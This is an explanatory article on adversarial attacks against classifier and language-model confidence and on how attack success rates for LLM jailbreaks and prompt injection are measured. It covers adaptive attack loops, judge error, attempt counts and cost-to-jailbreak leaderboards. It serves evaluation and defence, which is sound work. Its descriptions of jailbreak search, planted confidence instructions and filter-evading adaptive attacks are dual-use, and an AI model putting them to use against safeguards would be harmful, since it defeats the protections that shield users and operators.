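An attacker can also target the reviewers by lowering the model's confidence on every input. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) describes a hospital that orders more tests whenever a model is uncertain about a patient's data. An attacker could overload this hospital without knowing any correct diagnoses. Emde and colleagues point out that if an operator withdraws a model whenever its calibration looks abnormal, an attacker can take the model out of service just by spoiling its calibration.

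Lenders use confidence to price risk as well as to approve or refuse loans. Suppose a model predicts with 60% confidence that an applicant will repay 10,000 dollars, and that a defaulter pays back nothing. The expected loss is 4,000 dollars. If an attacker raises the confidence to 95%, the prediction is still "will repay", but the lender will allow for a loss of only 500 dollars and be 3,500 dollars short on average. An attack that lowers the confidence makes good customers look risky, and the lender loses them to cheaper competitors.

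A model's operator, like an outside attacker, can have a motive to distort the model's confidence. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes how an operator can raise the model's uncertainty for chosen groups of users, and so quietly deny them service, while overall performance stays strong. It proposes a mechanism for auditing whether the reported confidence is genuine.

### Attacks that leave the label unchanged

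Galil and El-Yaniv showed that such attacks are easy to carry out on image classifiers. Their method works as follows when the attacker knows the model's parameters:

1. Compute the gradient of the model's confidence in the label it currently predicts.
2. If that label is correct, move every number in the image by ε in the direction that lowers the confidence. If it is wrong, move them in the direction that raises it.
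3. If the label has changed, halve ε and try again, up to 15 times. If no step is small enough, leave the image as it was.

The changes can be smaller than in an ordinary attack because they don't have to change the predicted label. With ε at 0.005 on a colour scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3/255, the accuracy of EfficientNetB0, an ImageNet network, stayed at 77.67%. But nearly all of the most confident 20% of its predictions were now wrong, and the area under the risk-coverage curve rose from 0.069 to 0.553. For a model with error rate $e$, the worst possible area is $e(1 + \ln(1/e))$, reached when every wrong prediction has higher confidence than every correct one. That comes to 0.558 here, so the attack did almost as much damage as was possible at this accuracy.

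Attackers who could see only the predicted labels did less damage. They computed the gradient on ten other networks and used it to attack EfficientNetB0, which raised the area to 0.185 at the same ε and to 0.301 at ten times that ε.

SelectiveNet, a model built for selective prediction, has a separate output trained to reject doubtful inputs, but it fared no better. One version had 94.83% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and erred on only 0.12% of the images it ranked as most reliable, which made up 64.8% of the test set. An attack that left accuracy unchanged raised this error rate to 7.96% at the same coverage. Those errors amount to 5.16% of the test set (7.96% of 64.8%), and the model's overall error rate is 5.17%, so nearly all of its mistakes were among the images it ranked as most reliable.

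The method has two limits. First, the attacker needs to know which predictions are wrong, although he can guess using another accurate model, or instead raise the confidence of every "approve" and lower that of every "refuse". Second, the smallest budgets tested allow only changes too small for an ordinary image file to store. At ε = 0.0005, each colour value moves by about an eighth of one level, so saving the image with 256 levels per colour would round the change away.

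Emde and colleagues generalized the attack. Their attacker chooses a label $\omega$, either the correct one or the predicted one, and a sign $\eta$, which decides whether its probability goes down or up. With $f$ for the model's probabilities, $F$ for its predicted label and $L$ for cross-entropy, he solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon,\; F(x+\delta) = F(x)} \eta\, L\big(f(x+\delta), \omega\big), \qquad \eta \in \{+1, -1\}$$

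The condition on $F$ keeps the label fixed. The table gives their calibration errors for a ResNet50 on ImageNet with a budget of 2/255, using bins with equal numbers of predictions.

| Attack | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.70% | 9.03% |
| Lower the correct label's probability | 47.23% | 11.62% |
| Raise the correct label's probability | 1.06% | 7.36% |
| Lower the predicted label's probability | 25.17% | 13.54% |
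| Raise the predicted label's probability | 23.72% | 0.91% |

With standard training, the worst attack, which lowers the correct label's probability, raised the calibration error from 3.70% to 47.23%. It is so effective because it reduces confidence in correct predictions and can also increase confidence in wrong ones, since the probability taken from the correct label can go to the wrong label. Raising the predicted label's probability instead gives a calibration error of 23.72%. This is about what one would expect if nearly every confidence score went to 100%, since a standard ResNet50 is wrong on roughly 24% of ImageNet.

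After adversarial training, the worst attack raised the calibration error only from 9.03% to 13.54%. One attack reduced it to 0.91%, because the model was underconfident and the attacker pushed its confidence scores up. A tester who tried only that attack would conclude that the model is better calibrated under attack than without one.

A low ECE can be misleading when a model is accurate. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) used only queries to attack a ResNet-50 that recognizes 97.2% of German traffic signs correctly. When they lowered the confidence of correct predictions and raised that of wrong ones, the ECE rose from 1.9% to 41.9%, after a median of 102 queries per image. When they raised all confidences, the ECE was only 2.9%, but the average confidence was 99.8%. Since 2.8% of the labels were wrong, the average could be that high only if the wrong labels had an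 average confidence above 90%. A car that slows down when its vision component is uncertain would not slow down for most of the misread signs.

Attacks on confidence can also be harder to detect than attacks that change labels. The detector SpectralDefense distinguished altered traffic-sign images from normal ones with 98% accuracy when the attacker used Square Attack to change labels. Accuracy fell to 79% when Obadinma and colleagues used the same search to lower confidence, and to 50.5%, about chance, when they used it to raise confidence. Against confidence attacks based on projected gradient descent, accuracy was at least 93%. A developer therefore can't assume that a detector built for label attacks will protect confidence scores, though it may help against some attackers.

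### Whether adversarial training protects confidence

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training protects a model's confidence estimates from attack. Galil and El-Yaniv tested one adversarially trained model and concluded that standard adversarial training gives no significant protection. Ledda and colleagues studied 23 robust models from RobustBench and concluded that adversarial training does protect confidence under common attacks, and that developers therefore need no special defence.

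Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. In the ImageNet results above, adversarial training helps by any standard, since 13.54% is far better than 47.23%. On CIFAR-10, however, with a budget of 8/255, Emde and colleagues found that the worst attack raised the calibration error of an ordinary network from 3.06% to 18.79%, and that of an adversarially trained network from 20.69% to 25.59%. The attack increased the adversarially trained network's error by less, but that network was already worse calibrated without an attack than the ordinary network was under attack.

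Ledda and colleagues offer an explanation for this underconfidence. Suppose there are two labels, A and B, that inputs of a certain kind have label A with probability $z$, and that an attacker can shift the model's output by $\beta$. The model gives A a probability of $\alpha$. During adversarial training it sees each input after the attacker has lowered the probability of the correct label, so its average loss is

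$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta) - (1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$$

Without an attacker, $\alpha = z$ and the model is calibrated. If $z$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the best output is 0.74. The model therefore learns to understate its confidence, which leaves more room before an attacker can make it overconfident. The derivation assumes two labels and training that reaches its optimum, so it is a guide to what happens in real networks, as Ledda and colleagues present it.

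Their experiments are mostly consistent with this. They ran 150 steps of projected gradient descent on 8,000 images per dataset, once to raise and once to lower the model's certainty, and recorded a signed calibration error, which is positive for underconfidence and negative for overconfidence. The table shows four of the eight ImageNet models.

| Model | Accuracy under label attacks | No attack | Confidence lowered | Confidence raised |
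|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 59.56% | +16 points | +27 | +7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 58.48% | +16 points | +24 | +2 |
| ResNet-50, 2019 | 29.22% | +6 points | +20 | −20 |
| ResNet-50, 2020 | 26.24% | −1 point | +11 | −28 |

The two large models never become overconfident on average, but they start out 16 points underconfident. The ResNets start out better calibrated but become overconfident by 20 and 28 points. Two other models that, like the ResNets, have low accuracy under attack also become overconfident. Adversarial training alone is not enough to prevent overconfidence, so the developer has to check the particular model.

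The study's main ranking also favours models with stable uncertainty, even if their confidence is poorly calibrated. It orders models by how widely an attacker can vary their uncertainty on each image, so the model whose confidence is always 70% would come first. The ResNet-18 that came second of 15 on CIFAR-10 was underconfident by 39 points before any attack. Ledda and colleagues mark the result of the model that actually ranked first as unreliable because it masks its gradients. Gradient masking can therefore inflate robustness figures for confidence, just as it does for accuracy.

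Signed errors can also cancel, so a value near zero may combine overconfidence in wrong labels with underconfidence in correct ones. The calibration results don't include the attack that causes both at once. The study's results tables also don't include an undefended model, so readers can't use them to tell how much adversarial training helped.

Ledda and colleagues also tested whether confidence still helps models recognize unfamiliar images under attack. They mixed CIFAR-10 images with images from categories the models had never seen, then measured how often a model was less certain about a random unfamiliar image than about a random familiar one. Guessing would score 50%. Without an attack, six robust models scored between 82% and 84%. When the attacker made the unfamiliar images look familiar, with a budget of 8/255, five models fell to between 64% and 68%, and the sixth fell to 35%.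 The five still did better than guessing, but a safety fallback that depends on spotting unfamiliar inputs would miss many of those inputs.

The evidence supports only the claim that adversarial training often reduces how far an attacker can move an image classifier's confidence, and usually makes the classifier underconfident on ordinary inputs. The 23 models were attacked in the norm and at the budget that RobustBench uses to rank them. Robust models lose accuracy when the norm changes, so their confidence may not hold up against new kinds of attack either. If a developer corrects the underconfidence after training, the model needs a new attack test, because some of the protection may have come from the low confidence scores.

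### Confidence that a language model states in words

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, but many providers don't show users these probabilities. Users can instead ask the model to state its confidence as part of its answer. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) compares four ways of asking. The table gives the average confidence of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on questions that require several steps of reasoning.

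| What the prompt asks for | Average confidence |
|---|---|
| An answer and a confidence score | 43.2% |
| Reasoning first, then an answer and a score | 92.4% |
| A score for each step, then an answer and an overall score | 83.6% |
| Several sampled answers with reasoning; the most common answer and the average score | 87% to 90% |

Every row uses the same model and questions, with no attack. The first two rows could both be calibrated only if reasoning raised accuracy by 49 points. GPT-3.5's stated confidence varied much less, at 96.3% and 94.7% for the same two prompts. A calibration figure for stated confidence therefore applies only to the model and prompt used to measure it.

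The scores also seem to depend too little on the question. The models rarely gave low confidence. As Obadinma and Zhu deleted more words from the questions, starting with the most important, the answers changed more often. But average confidence moved by less than 15 points even when most of the question was gone, whereas a person would become much less sure of the answer.

The attack searched for small changes to the prompt, such as typos, synonyms, swapped words and deletions, that lowered the stated confidence while keeping the meaning similar. The most effective kind of word change lowered the confidence of Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 on 42.5% of questions, by 17.6 points on average. The same kind of attack lowered GPT-4o's confidence on 37.9% of questions, by 11.1 points.

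The attacker can also add a string of words to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, without changing the questions. A successful string affects every later user. Obadinma and Zhu built such strings from a list of about 2,000 words related to uncertainty, repeatedly recombining the strings that lowered confidence most. In the worst case, average confidence fell by 29.5 points, compared with 1.3 points for random words on the same subject. The average drop was 10.3 points for Llama-3-8B and 1.6 points for GPT-3.5.

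Unlike the image attacks, these attacks can change the model's answer as well as its confidence. The word changes altered 42% of initially correct answers and 74% of initially wrong ones. A drop in confidence is therefore hard to interpret, since lower confidence is appropriate if the new answer is wrong. The calibration error under attack is more informative than the size of the drop, and Obadinma and Zhu report that the attacks left the models noticeably underconfident.

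Attacks aimed only at accuracy can be more dangerous. When film reviews were altered to make models misjudge them, accuracy fell but stated confidence dropped by at most five points. This can mislead anyone relying on the confidence score, because the model is wrong more often and almost as sure as before. The paper instead treats the small drop as a sign that stated confidence is robust.

The tested defences were of little use. SmoothLLM, which randomly changes the prompt before the model processes it, did little to undo the attacks and altered Llama-3-8B's stated confidence on at least 71.5% of prompts that contained no attack. Filters for detecting unnatural text usually missed most of the attacks.

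The experiments have two important gaps. They tested only attacks meant to lower confidence, but an attacker would need to raise it to get a wrong answer past a confidence threshold. Phrases telling the models to be more or less confident caused very large shifts, so an attacker might need only a sentence hidden in a document that the model reads. The experiments also used Llama-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which all date from 2024 or earlier, so a developer can't use the results to judge whether a current model is vulnerable.

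### Which confidence figures to report

For ordinary inputs, a report should give the ECE with its binning method and the number of test inputs, the Brier score, and a reliability diagram that shows how many predictions each bin contains. If the system acts on a threshold, the report should add the share of cases below it and the error rate above it, so that an operator can work out how many reviewers to hire and how many mistakes will go unreviewed. If the system uses confidence to decide who gets a service, the report should also give these figures separately for each group of users.

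The tester should then repeat all of these measurements under attack, with the same attack budget as for accuracy. The tests should include at least three attacks that leave the predicted label unchanged: one that lowers every confidence score, one that raises every score, and one that lowers the scores of correct labels and raises those of wrong ones. Each attack should have its own row in the table, because an average could hide the damage. The table should also include an ordinary attack that changes the labels, and report the system's confidence in the wrong labels that result. The tester must use the same threshold as in deployment, because adjusting it after seeing the attack gives the system an advantage it won't have in practice.

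The highest calibration error that the attacks produce is only a lower bound on the worst case. Emde and colleagues also compute upper bounds for some image classifiers.

For a language model, the report should also include the exact wording used to elicit confidence, the number of answers sampled, and how often the answer changed under attack. The tests should include planted instructions to state high confidence, because an attacker can try this with almost no effort.

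## Attack success rates for language models and agents

Testers also measure the robustness of language models and agents by attacking them, but they can't just copy the method used for images. There is usually no perturbation budget, the same prompt can produce different answers, and deciding whether an answer is harmful is harder than checking a label. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. This rate depends heavily on several choices the tester makes. For example, published rates for Claude Opus 4.5 range from 4.7% to 63.0% depending only on how many attempts the attacker gets.

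### How testers arrive at a rate

The table describes an invented test of the email agent from the first section.

| Part of the test | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goals | 50 harmful actions, such as forwarding a password-reset link to the attacker |
| Attack method | Emails from a second language model, which sees how the agent reacted to the previous one |
| Attempts | 20 per goal |
| System configuration | Model version, standing instructions, tools, reasoning effort, and which filters are on |
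| Judge | A program that searches the agent's log for the harmful action |
| Aggregation | The attacker reaches a goal if any of the 20 attempts succeeds |

Suppose that 60 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread over 15 of the 50 goals. The ASR is 6% per attempt and 30% per goal, and a report could call either one "the attack success rate". If the tester switched off a filter that would have stopped 45 of the 60 successful attempts, the deployed system's rate is 1.5% per attempt. A judge that also counted cases where the agent drafted the email but didn't send it would give a higher rate.

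### When two rates are comparable

Nobody would prefer a drug because more of its patients were alive after two years than another drug's patients after three. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that published comparisons of attack success rates often have this flaw. They give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful:

- Conceptual coherence: the two rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. To check this, a reader needs to know what counts as success, which goals the test is meant to represent, and the conditions of the attack, including the number of attempts.
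- Measurement validity: the goals and the judge that the testers actually used measure those quantities accurately.

A published comparison of two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, failed the first condition. One jailbreak, generation exploitation, leaves the request alone and varies the settings that control how the model picks its next word. Its developers reported an ASR of 89%, against 31% for greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which searches for a string of characters to add to the request. But they sampled only one answer per goal for GCG. For their own method they sampled 8 answers under each of 49 settings and submitted the most promising of the 392 to the judge. If each answer has just a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is

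$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 98\%$$

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models with 100 goals, sampling 49 answers per goal under every setting. The success rate per answer stayed near 20% under nearly all the settings, but the share of goals with at least one success in 49 answers rose as the settings made the answers more varied. Those settings reduced the chance of success on many goals, but they raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above zero, which is enough to make at least one success in 49 tries noticeably more likely.

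Repeating a request can also work about as well as an elaborate jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from another study and sent each one, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study had reached 88% with about as many attempts, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies' judges weren't identical, so the five-point difference means little. Researchers who propose a new jailbreak should show that it succeeds more often than sending the unaltered request 50 times.

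The same 160 requests fail the second condition because many are harmless, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. The original study reported an ASR above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for political activities, which OpenAI banned. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found that answering would clearly break the policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A high ASR on such requests mostly shows that the models answer ordinary questions.

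### One attempt, ten and a hundred

There is nothing wrong with giving the attacker many attempts, since real attackers can often try again. The number just has to be part of the result. "ASR at k" is the share of goals that the attacker reaches within $k$ attempts. If there are $n$ goals, and each attempt at goal $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{ASR at } k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,1-(1-p_i)^k\,\big]$$

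The published attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, are 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. The table compares them with rates for three invented sets of goals.

| | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | |
| Every attempt at every goal succeeds 4.7% of the time | 4.7% | 38.2% | 99.2% | 100% |
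| 7.5% for 63% of the goals, never for the rest | 4.7% | 34.1% | 63.0% | 63.0% |
| 8.1% for 57% of the goals, 0.15% for the rest | 4.7% | 33.1% | 63.0% | 90.4% |

If all goals were equally hard, a hundred attempts would reach nearly all of them. The published figure is far lower, so the goals probably differ greatly in difficulty, although attempts that are similar and tend to fail together would have a similar effect. The last two rows both fit the published rates to within about half a point, but in one, more than a third of the goals can never be reached, while in the other, every goal can be reached eventually and 1,000 attempts reach nine in ten. Readers therefore can't extrapolate beyond the number of attempts tested. An attacker who learns from each failure may also do better than the formula predicts.

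A success rate for a single attempt is even less informative about a persistent attacker. If the rate is 4.7% at one attempt, then under the formula it could be anywhere from 4.7% to 99.2% at a hundred attempts. It stays at 4.7% if the attacker always succeeds on a few goals and never on the others, and it reaches 99.2% if all goals are equally hard.

These three rates are also comparable with another model's only if the tests match. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes two kinds of test for prompt injection. One is a tool-use benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests and secures AI models. The other consists of adaptive attacks, with separate results for coding, operating a computer and browsing the web.

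### Errors by the judge

The judge is often another language model, and it makes two kinds of mistake. It can miss a success, or count a failure as one. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For single attempts, the measured rate is on average

$$\text{ASR} = t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

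Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable systems and a judge that is equally accurate on both. The error rates in the table follow from their figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Overall accuracy of the judge | 80% | 80% |
| Successes that the judge recognizes | 76% | 90% |
| Failures that it counts as successes | 16% | 30% |
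| Measured ASR | 46% | 60% |

System B looks much worse only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers. Such errors can reverse a ranking. In an earlier study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge gave the same jailbreak a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT-based judge gave it 64% and 36%.

A tester can correct for the errors by having people label a sample of answers from each system, estimating $t$ and $f$ from the labels, and solving for the true rate:

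$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - f}{t - f}$$

For system A, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 50%. The tester needs a separate sample for each system, and for each jailbreak if the jailbreaks produce different kinds of answers. Jailbreak studies rarely report this.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A low attack success rate can also mean that the attacks were weak, as with images. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported success rates near zero, but they had usually measured them with a static set of attacks collected beforehand or with general-purpose attacks not adapted to the defence.

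Nasr and colleagues used attacks that run in a loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores how close each came to succeeding, keeps the best, and uses them to propose the next round. They ran the loop in four ways:

- Gradients, as for images. These were unreliable, because text can't change by tiny steps and a small change of wording can alter the model's behaviour unpredictably.
- Reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for successful ones.
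- Search, in which a language model rewrites the most promising candidates over many generations.
- People, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack method they thought most likely to work and checked the successes by hand. The table gives the results of the automated attacks.

| Type of defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
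|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 defences) | Extra instructions mark or repeat the user's task, or tell the model to resist harmful requests | Above 95% for all three |
| Training (3) | The developer trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filters (4) | A separate classifier blocks suspicious text | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden checks (2) | The system uses a test unknown to the attacker to detect that a text has diverted the model | 95% for MELON; Data Sentinel failed in every case |

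Two of the prompting defences had let through as few as 1% of the static attacks from a standard benchmark. MetaSecAlign, one of the trained models, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on the same benchmark, and the adaptive attack raised it to 96%.

MELON defends an agent by running it twice, the second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the text it was reading rather than from the user. An attacker who knew nothing about this check succeeded 76% of the time, and one who had the paper and the code succeeded 95%. Developers should report the second figure, because a defence that depends on secrecy gets weaker once someone describes it.

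On a subset of the scenarios, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, and the group of human attackers succeeded on every scenario. A scenario counted as a human success if anyone in the group broke it, so the 100% rate describes the group rather than a single attacker. The comparison still shows that automated attacks miss weaknesses that people find.

Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences and warn against ranking the defences by these rates. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence can be broken, not how much work it takes. A defence with a 95% attack success rate may still stop someone who gives up after three tries, and they accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. However, their attacks also got through several filters combined.

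These results make a near-zero attack success rate on a static attack set very weak evidence of robustness. They don't apply to agents whose design limits what injected text can do regardless of how the model interprets it.

### What developers and outside testers publish

Developers of large models choose their own tests for prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 keeps the structure of the previous card, with an external benchmark for tool use and adaptive attacks on coding, computer use and browsing. VentureBeat compared the documents of four developers after Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. By then, Anthropic's tests included a Gray Swan benchmark made with the UK AI Security Institute, an attack tool called Shade, and an internal browser test with 129 environments. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 used an internal test of connectors,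 which link a model to other services. Google divided its safety information on Gemini 3 between a model card and a separate report under its safety framework. Meta published tools and open models but no card for a closed model. Someone choosing between these models can't directly compare their attack success rates, because the attacks, goals and systems under test all differ.

Whether safeguards were on during a test matters as much as the choice of test. VentureBeat reported a hijack rate of 31% for Anthropic's browser agent before safeguards engaged. A customer who uses the agent with safeguards needs the rate with them on, but the rate without them is also worth publishing because it shows how much the customer depends on safeguards that an attacker may learn to evade. Readers also need to know whether each rate is per attempt or per scenario.

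Some reports give the share of attacks that a model resisted instead of the share that succeeded. This conveys the same information, but it makes improvements look smaller and remaining failures look less important. When a model goes from resisting 96% of attacks to resisting 98%, the attack success rate halves, from 4% to 2%.

An outside tester can at least run the same test on every developer's models. Gray Swan's public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* site gives results on 17 benchmarks. The table shows the site's rates for three models tested in November 2026. Each rate is the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with weapons.

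| Model | Developer | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 5.7% | 6.2% |

A rate of 1.4% could grow to anywhere from 1.4% to 76% at a hundred attempts, and a rate of 5.7% to anywhere from 5.7% to 99.7%, according to the formula for repeated attempts. The ranking in the table could therefore change for an attacker who keeps trying. Gray Swan keeps the benchmark's requests private to keep them out of training data. This is sensible, but outsiders can't check whether the requests are harmful.

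The attacks come from public competitions that Gray Swan runs, so a new model presumably faces many attacks that people developed against other models. During a competition, participants adapt their attacks to the model they are testing, without knowing which one it is. In the November 2026 competition, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, a success rate of 2.8% per message. The rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

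The 2.8% success rate is calculated per message, so a conversation that succeeds at the tenth message adds one success and nine failures. Counting conversations instead would give a higher rate from the same data. The 2.8% also combines very different attackers. Only 1,179 of the participants, about a quarter, broke any model, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Their results are more relevant to a developer who expects skilled attackers.

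An earlier Gray Swan competition used a stricter definition of success, under which attackers had to hijack the agent without the user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 prompt injection attempts on 13 models, and every model failed at least once. A rate under this definition can't be higher than the rate for hijacking alone, and it is closer to the harm that users should worry about, since a user who notices can step in. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes helped write the research paper on the competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). One of these institutes is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, which regards such competitions as a unique way to assess how secure AI systems are under attack.

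### The cost of breaking a safeguard

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measured robustness by estimating how much money an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak. They count a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. The domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, with 72 requests in each.

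They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 candidates at random. An experienced attacker put together another 500 by hand. To save money, they tested in three stages:

1. Try each candidate on 8 requests per domain, and keep it for the domains where it works on at least 4.
2. Try the remaining candidates on 24 new requests, and keep those that work on at least half.
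3. Try what is left on all 72 requests, and count a candidate as universal if it works on at least 75%.

The cost estimate assumes an attacker who works through the candidates in random order. He tries each on 8 requests, and if it works on at least half, he continues to 103, which is enough to tell a success rate of 75% from one of 85% fairly reliably. He stops at the first candidate that passes. With $c$ for the average price of one attempt, $s$ for the average chance that a candidate passes the first screen, $N$ for the number of candidates, and $W$ for the number expected to pass both tests, the cost is

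$$\text{cost} = c \times \big[\,8 + s\,(103-8)\,\big] \times \frac{N}{W} \times r$$

The factor $r$ is at least 1 and grows when the successful candidates are near-copies of one another. In an invented example, an attempt costs 2 cents, 10% of 1,000 candidates pass the screen, 20 are expected to pass both tests, and $r$ is 1.5. The attacker needs 17.5 attempts per candidate and goes through 50 candidates, which comes to about 26 dollars after multiplying by $r$. The table gives the estimates for real models in July 2026.

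| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

A price is easier to use than a success rate for judging who could afford an attack. It includes the failed jailbreak candidates and the work of checking that a jailbreak is reliable, which a success rate for the best jailbreak leaves out. When Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions behind the price estimate, the order of the models stayed the same.

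The dollar amounts are much less stable than the order. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24, while the table has $206. The lower figure comes from a simpler method, dividing the total spent on testing by the number of universal jailbreaks found. By that method cyber is Grok's cheapest domain to break, but in the table it is the most expensive of the four domains where Grok was broken. The announcement also says that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain tested. The technical report says only that $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. The report lists no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

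The entries of $14,200 mark domains where no candidate was universal. Timm and colleagues calculate this figure from a statistical limit on how common successes could be if none turned up. They state with 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least that much if a universal jailbreak exists. The confidence applies only to an attacker who searches at random among combinations of these 67 techniques. The figure is the same for all four models, with or without the cheap first screen, although screening cut the cost of breaking Grok and Gemini to between about a fifth and a tenth of the cost without it. The figure therefore seems to reflect the size of the test more than the strength of any one model.

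Judge error makes the biology column particularly uncertain. Five members of FAR.AI's team labelled 600 answers by hand. Measured against those labels, after a second check of the disagreements, the automated judge counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of successes. In biology it missed 20 of 60 successes. If it missed a third of the successes of every jailbreak, one that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67% and fall short of the 75% bar. The miss rate must vary, because the same procedure found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3, the previous version. The sample was roughly balanced between answers that the judge had passed and failed, so the rate for a very effective jailbreak could well be lower. Timm and colleagues argue that the errors don't affect the comparison between models, which is plausible given how far apart the models' results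 are. But a person should read the answers to the candidates that nearly passed before anyone relies on the biology results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Estimates based on random search also overstate the cost for experienced attackers. Of the 1,000 random candidates, 63 were universal in at least one domain for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 500 the experienced attacker assembled, 385 were universal in at least one domain for Grok and 231 for Gemini. An attacker with his judgement would usually succeed against Grok with the first or second candidate, and would pay for little more than checking it. The estimates leave out the cost of acquiring that judgement or building FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a particular attacker would pay.

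None of the 1,500 candidates worked well enough against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol to count as universal in any domain. Timm and colleagues fixed all of them in advance, leaving out attacks that adjust to the model's responses because they considered these too expensive to run at this scale. Most of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* had also done well against fixed attacks. FAR.AI's test is harder than the ones those defences passed because it used new combinations instead of published prompts, and it is good evidence that the two models resist cheap attacks. The models could still be vulnerable to an attacker who adapts, and the $14,200 does not indicate how much such an attacker would have to spend.

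## What a test with few or no failures shows

Some recent tests of language models ended without a single successful attack. An attack success rate of 0% rules out failure rates above some limit for the kinds of attack tested, and the limit is lower when there are more independent tests. The system can still fail at a rate below that limit.

### The limit after a clean test

Suppose that attacks succeed in a share $p$ of all scenarios of some kind, and a tester draws $n$ of these scenarios at random. The chance that no attack succeeds is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 10% and $n$ is 20, a clean result has a 12% chance, so it would be no great surprise. If $p$ is 50%, the chance is about one in a million, so a clean result practically rules this rate out. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5% and take as the upper limit the rate at which a clean result has exactly that chance:

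$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(0.05)$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalized this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 includes a test of prompt injections by professional attackers in 129 browser scenarios. None of the attacks succeeded when the model ran with auto mode, which is a set of safeguards that flags suspicious incoming content and blocks dangerous actions. The 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/129}$, or 2.3%. A system that fails in 2.3% of such scenarios would still have no failures in this test one time in 20. The probability that the true rate is below 2.3% also depends on what was known before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

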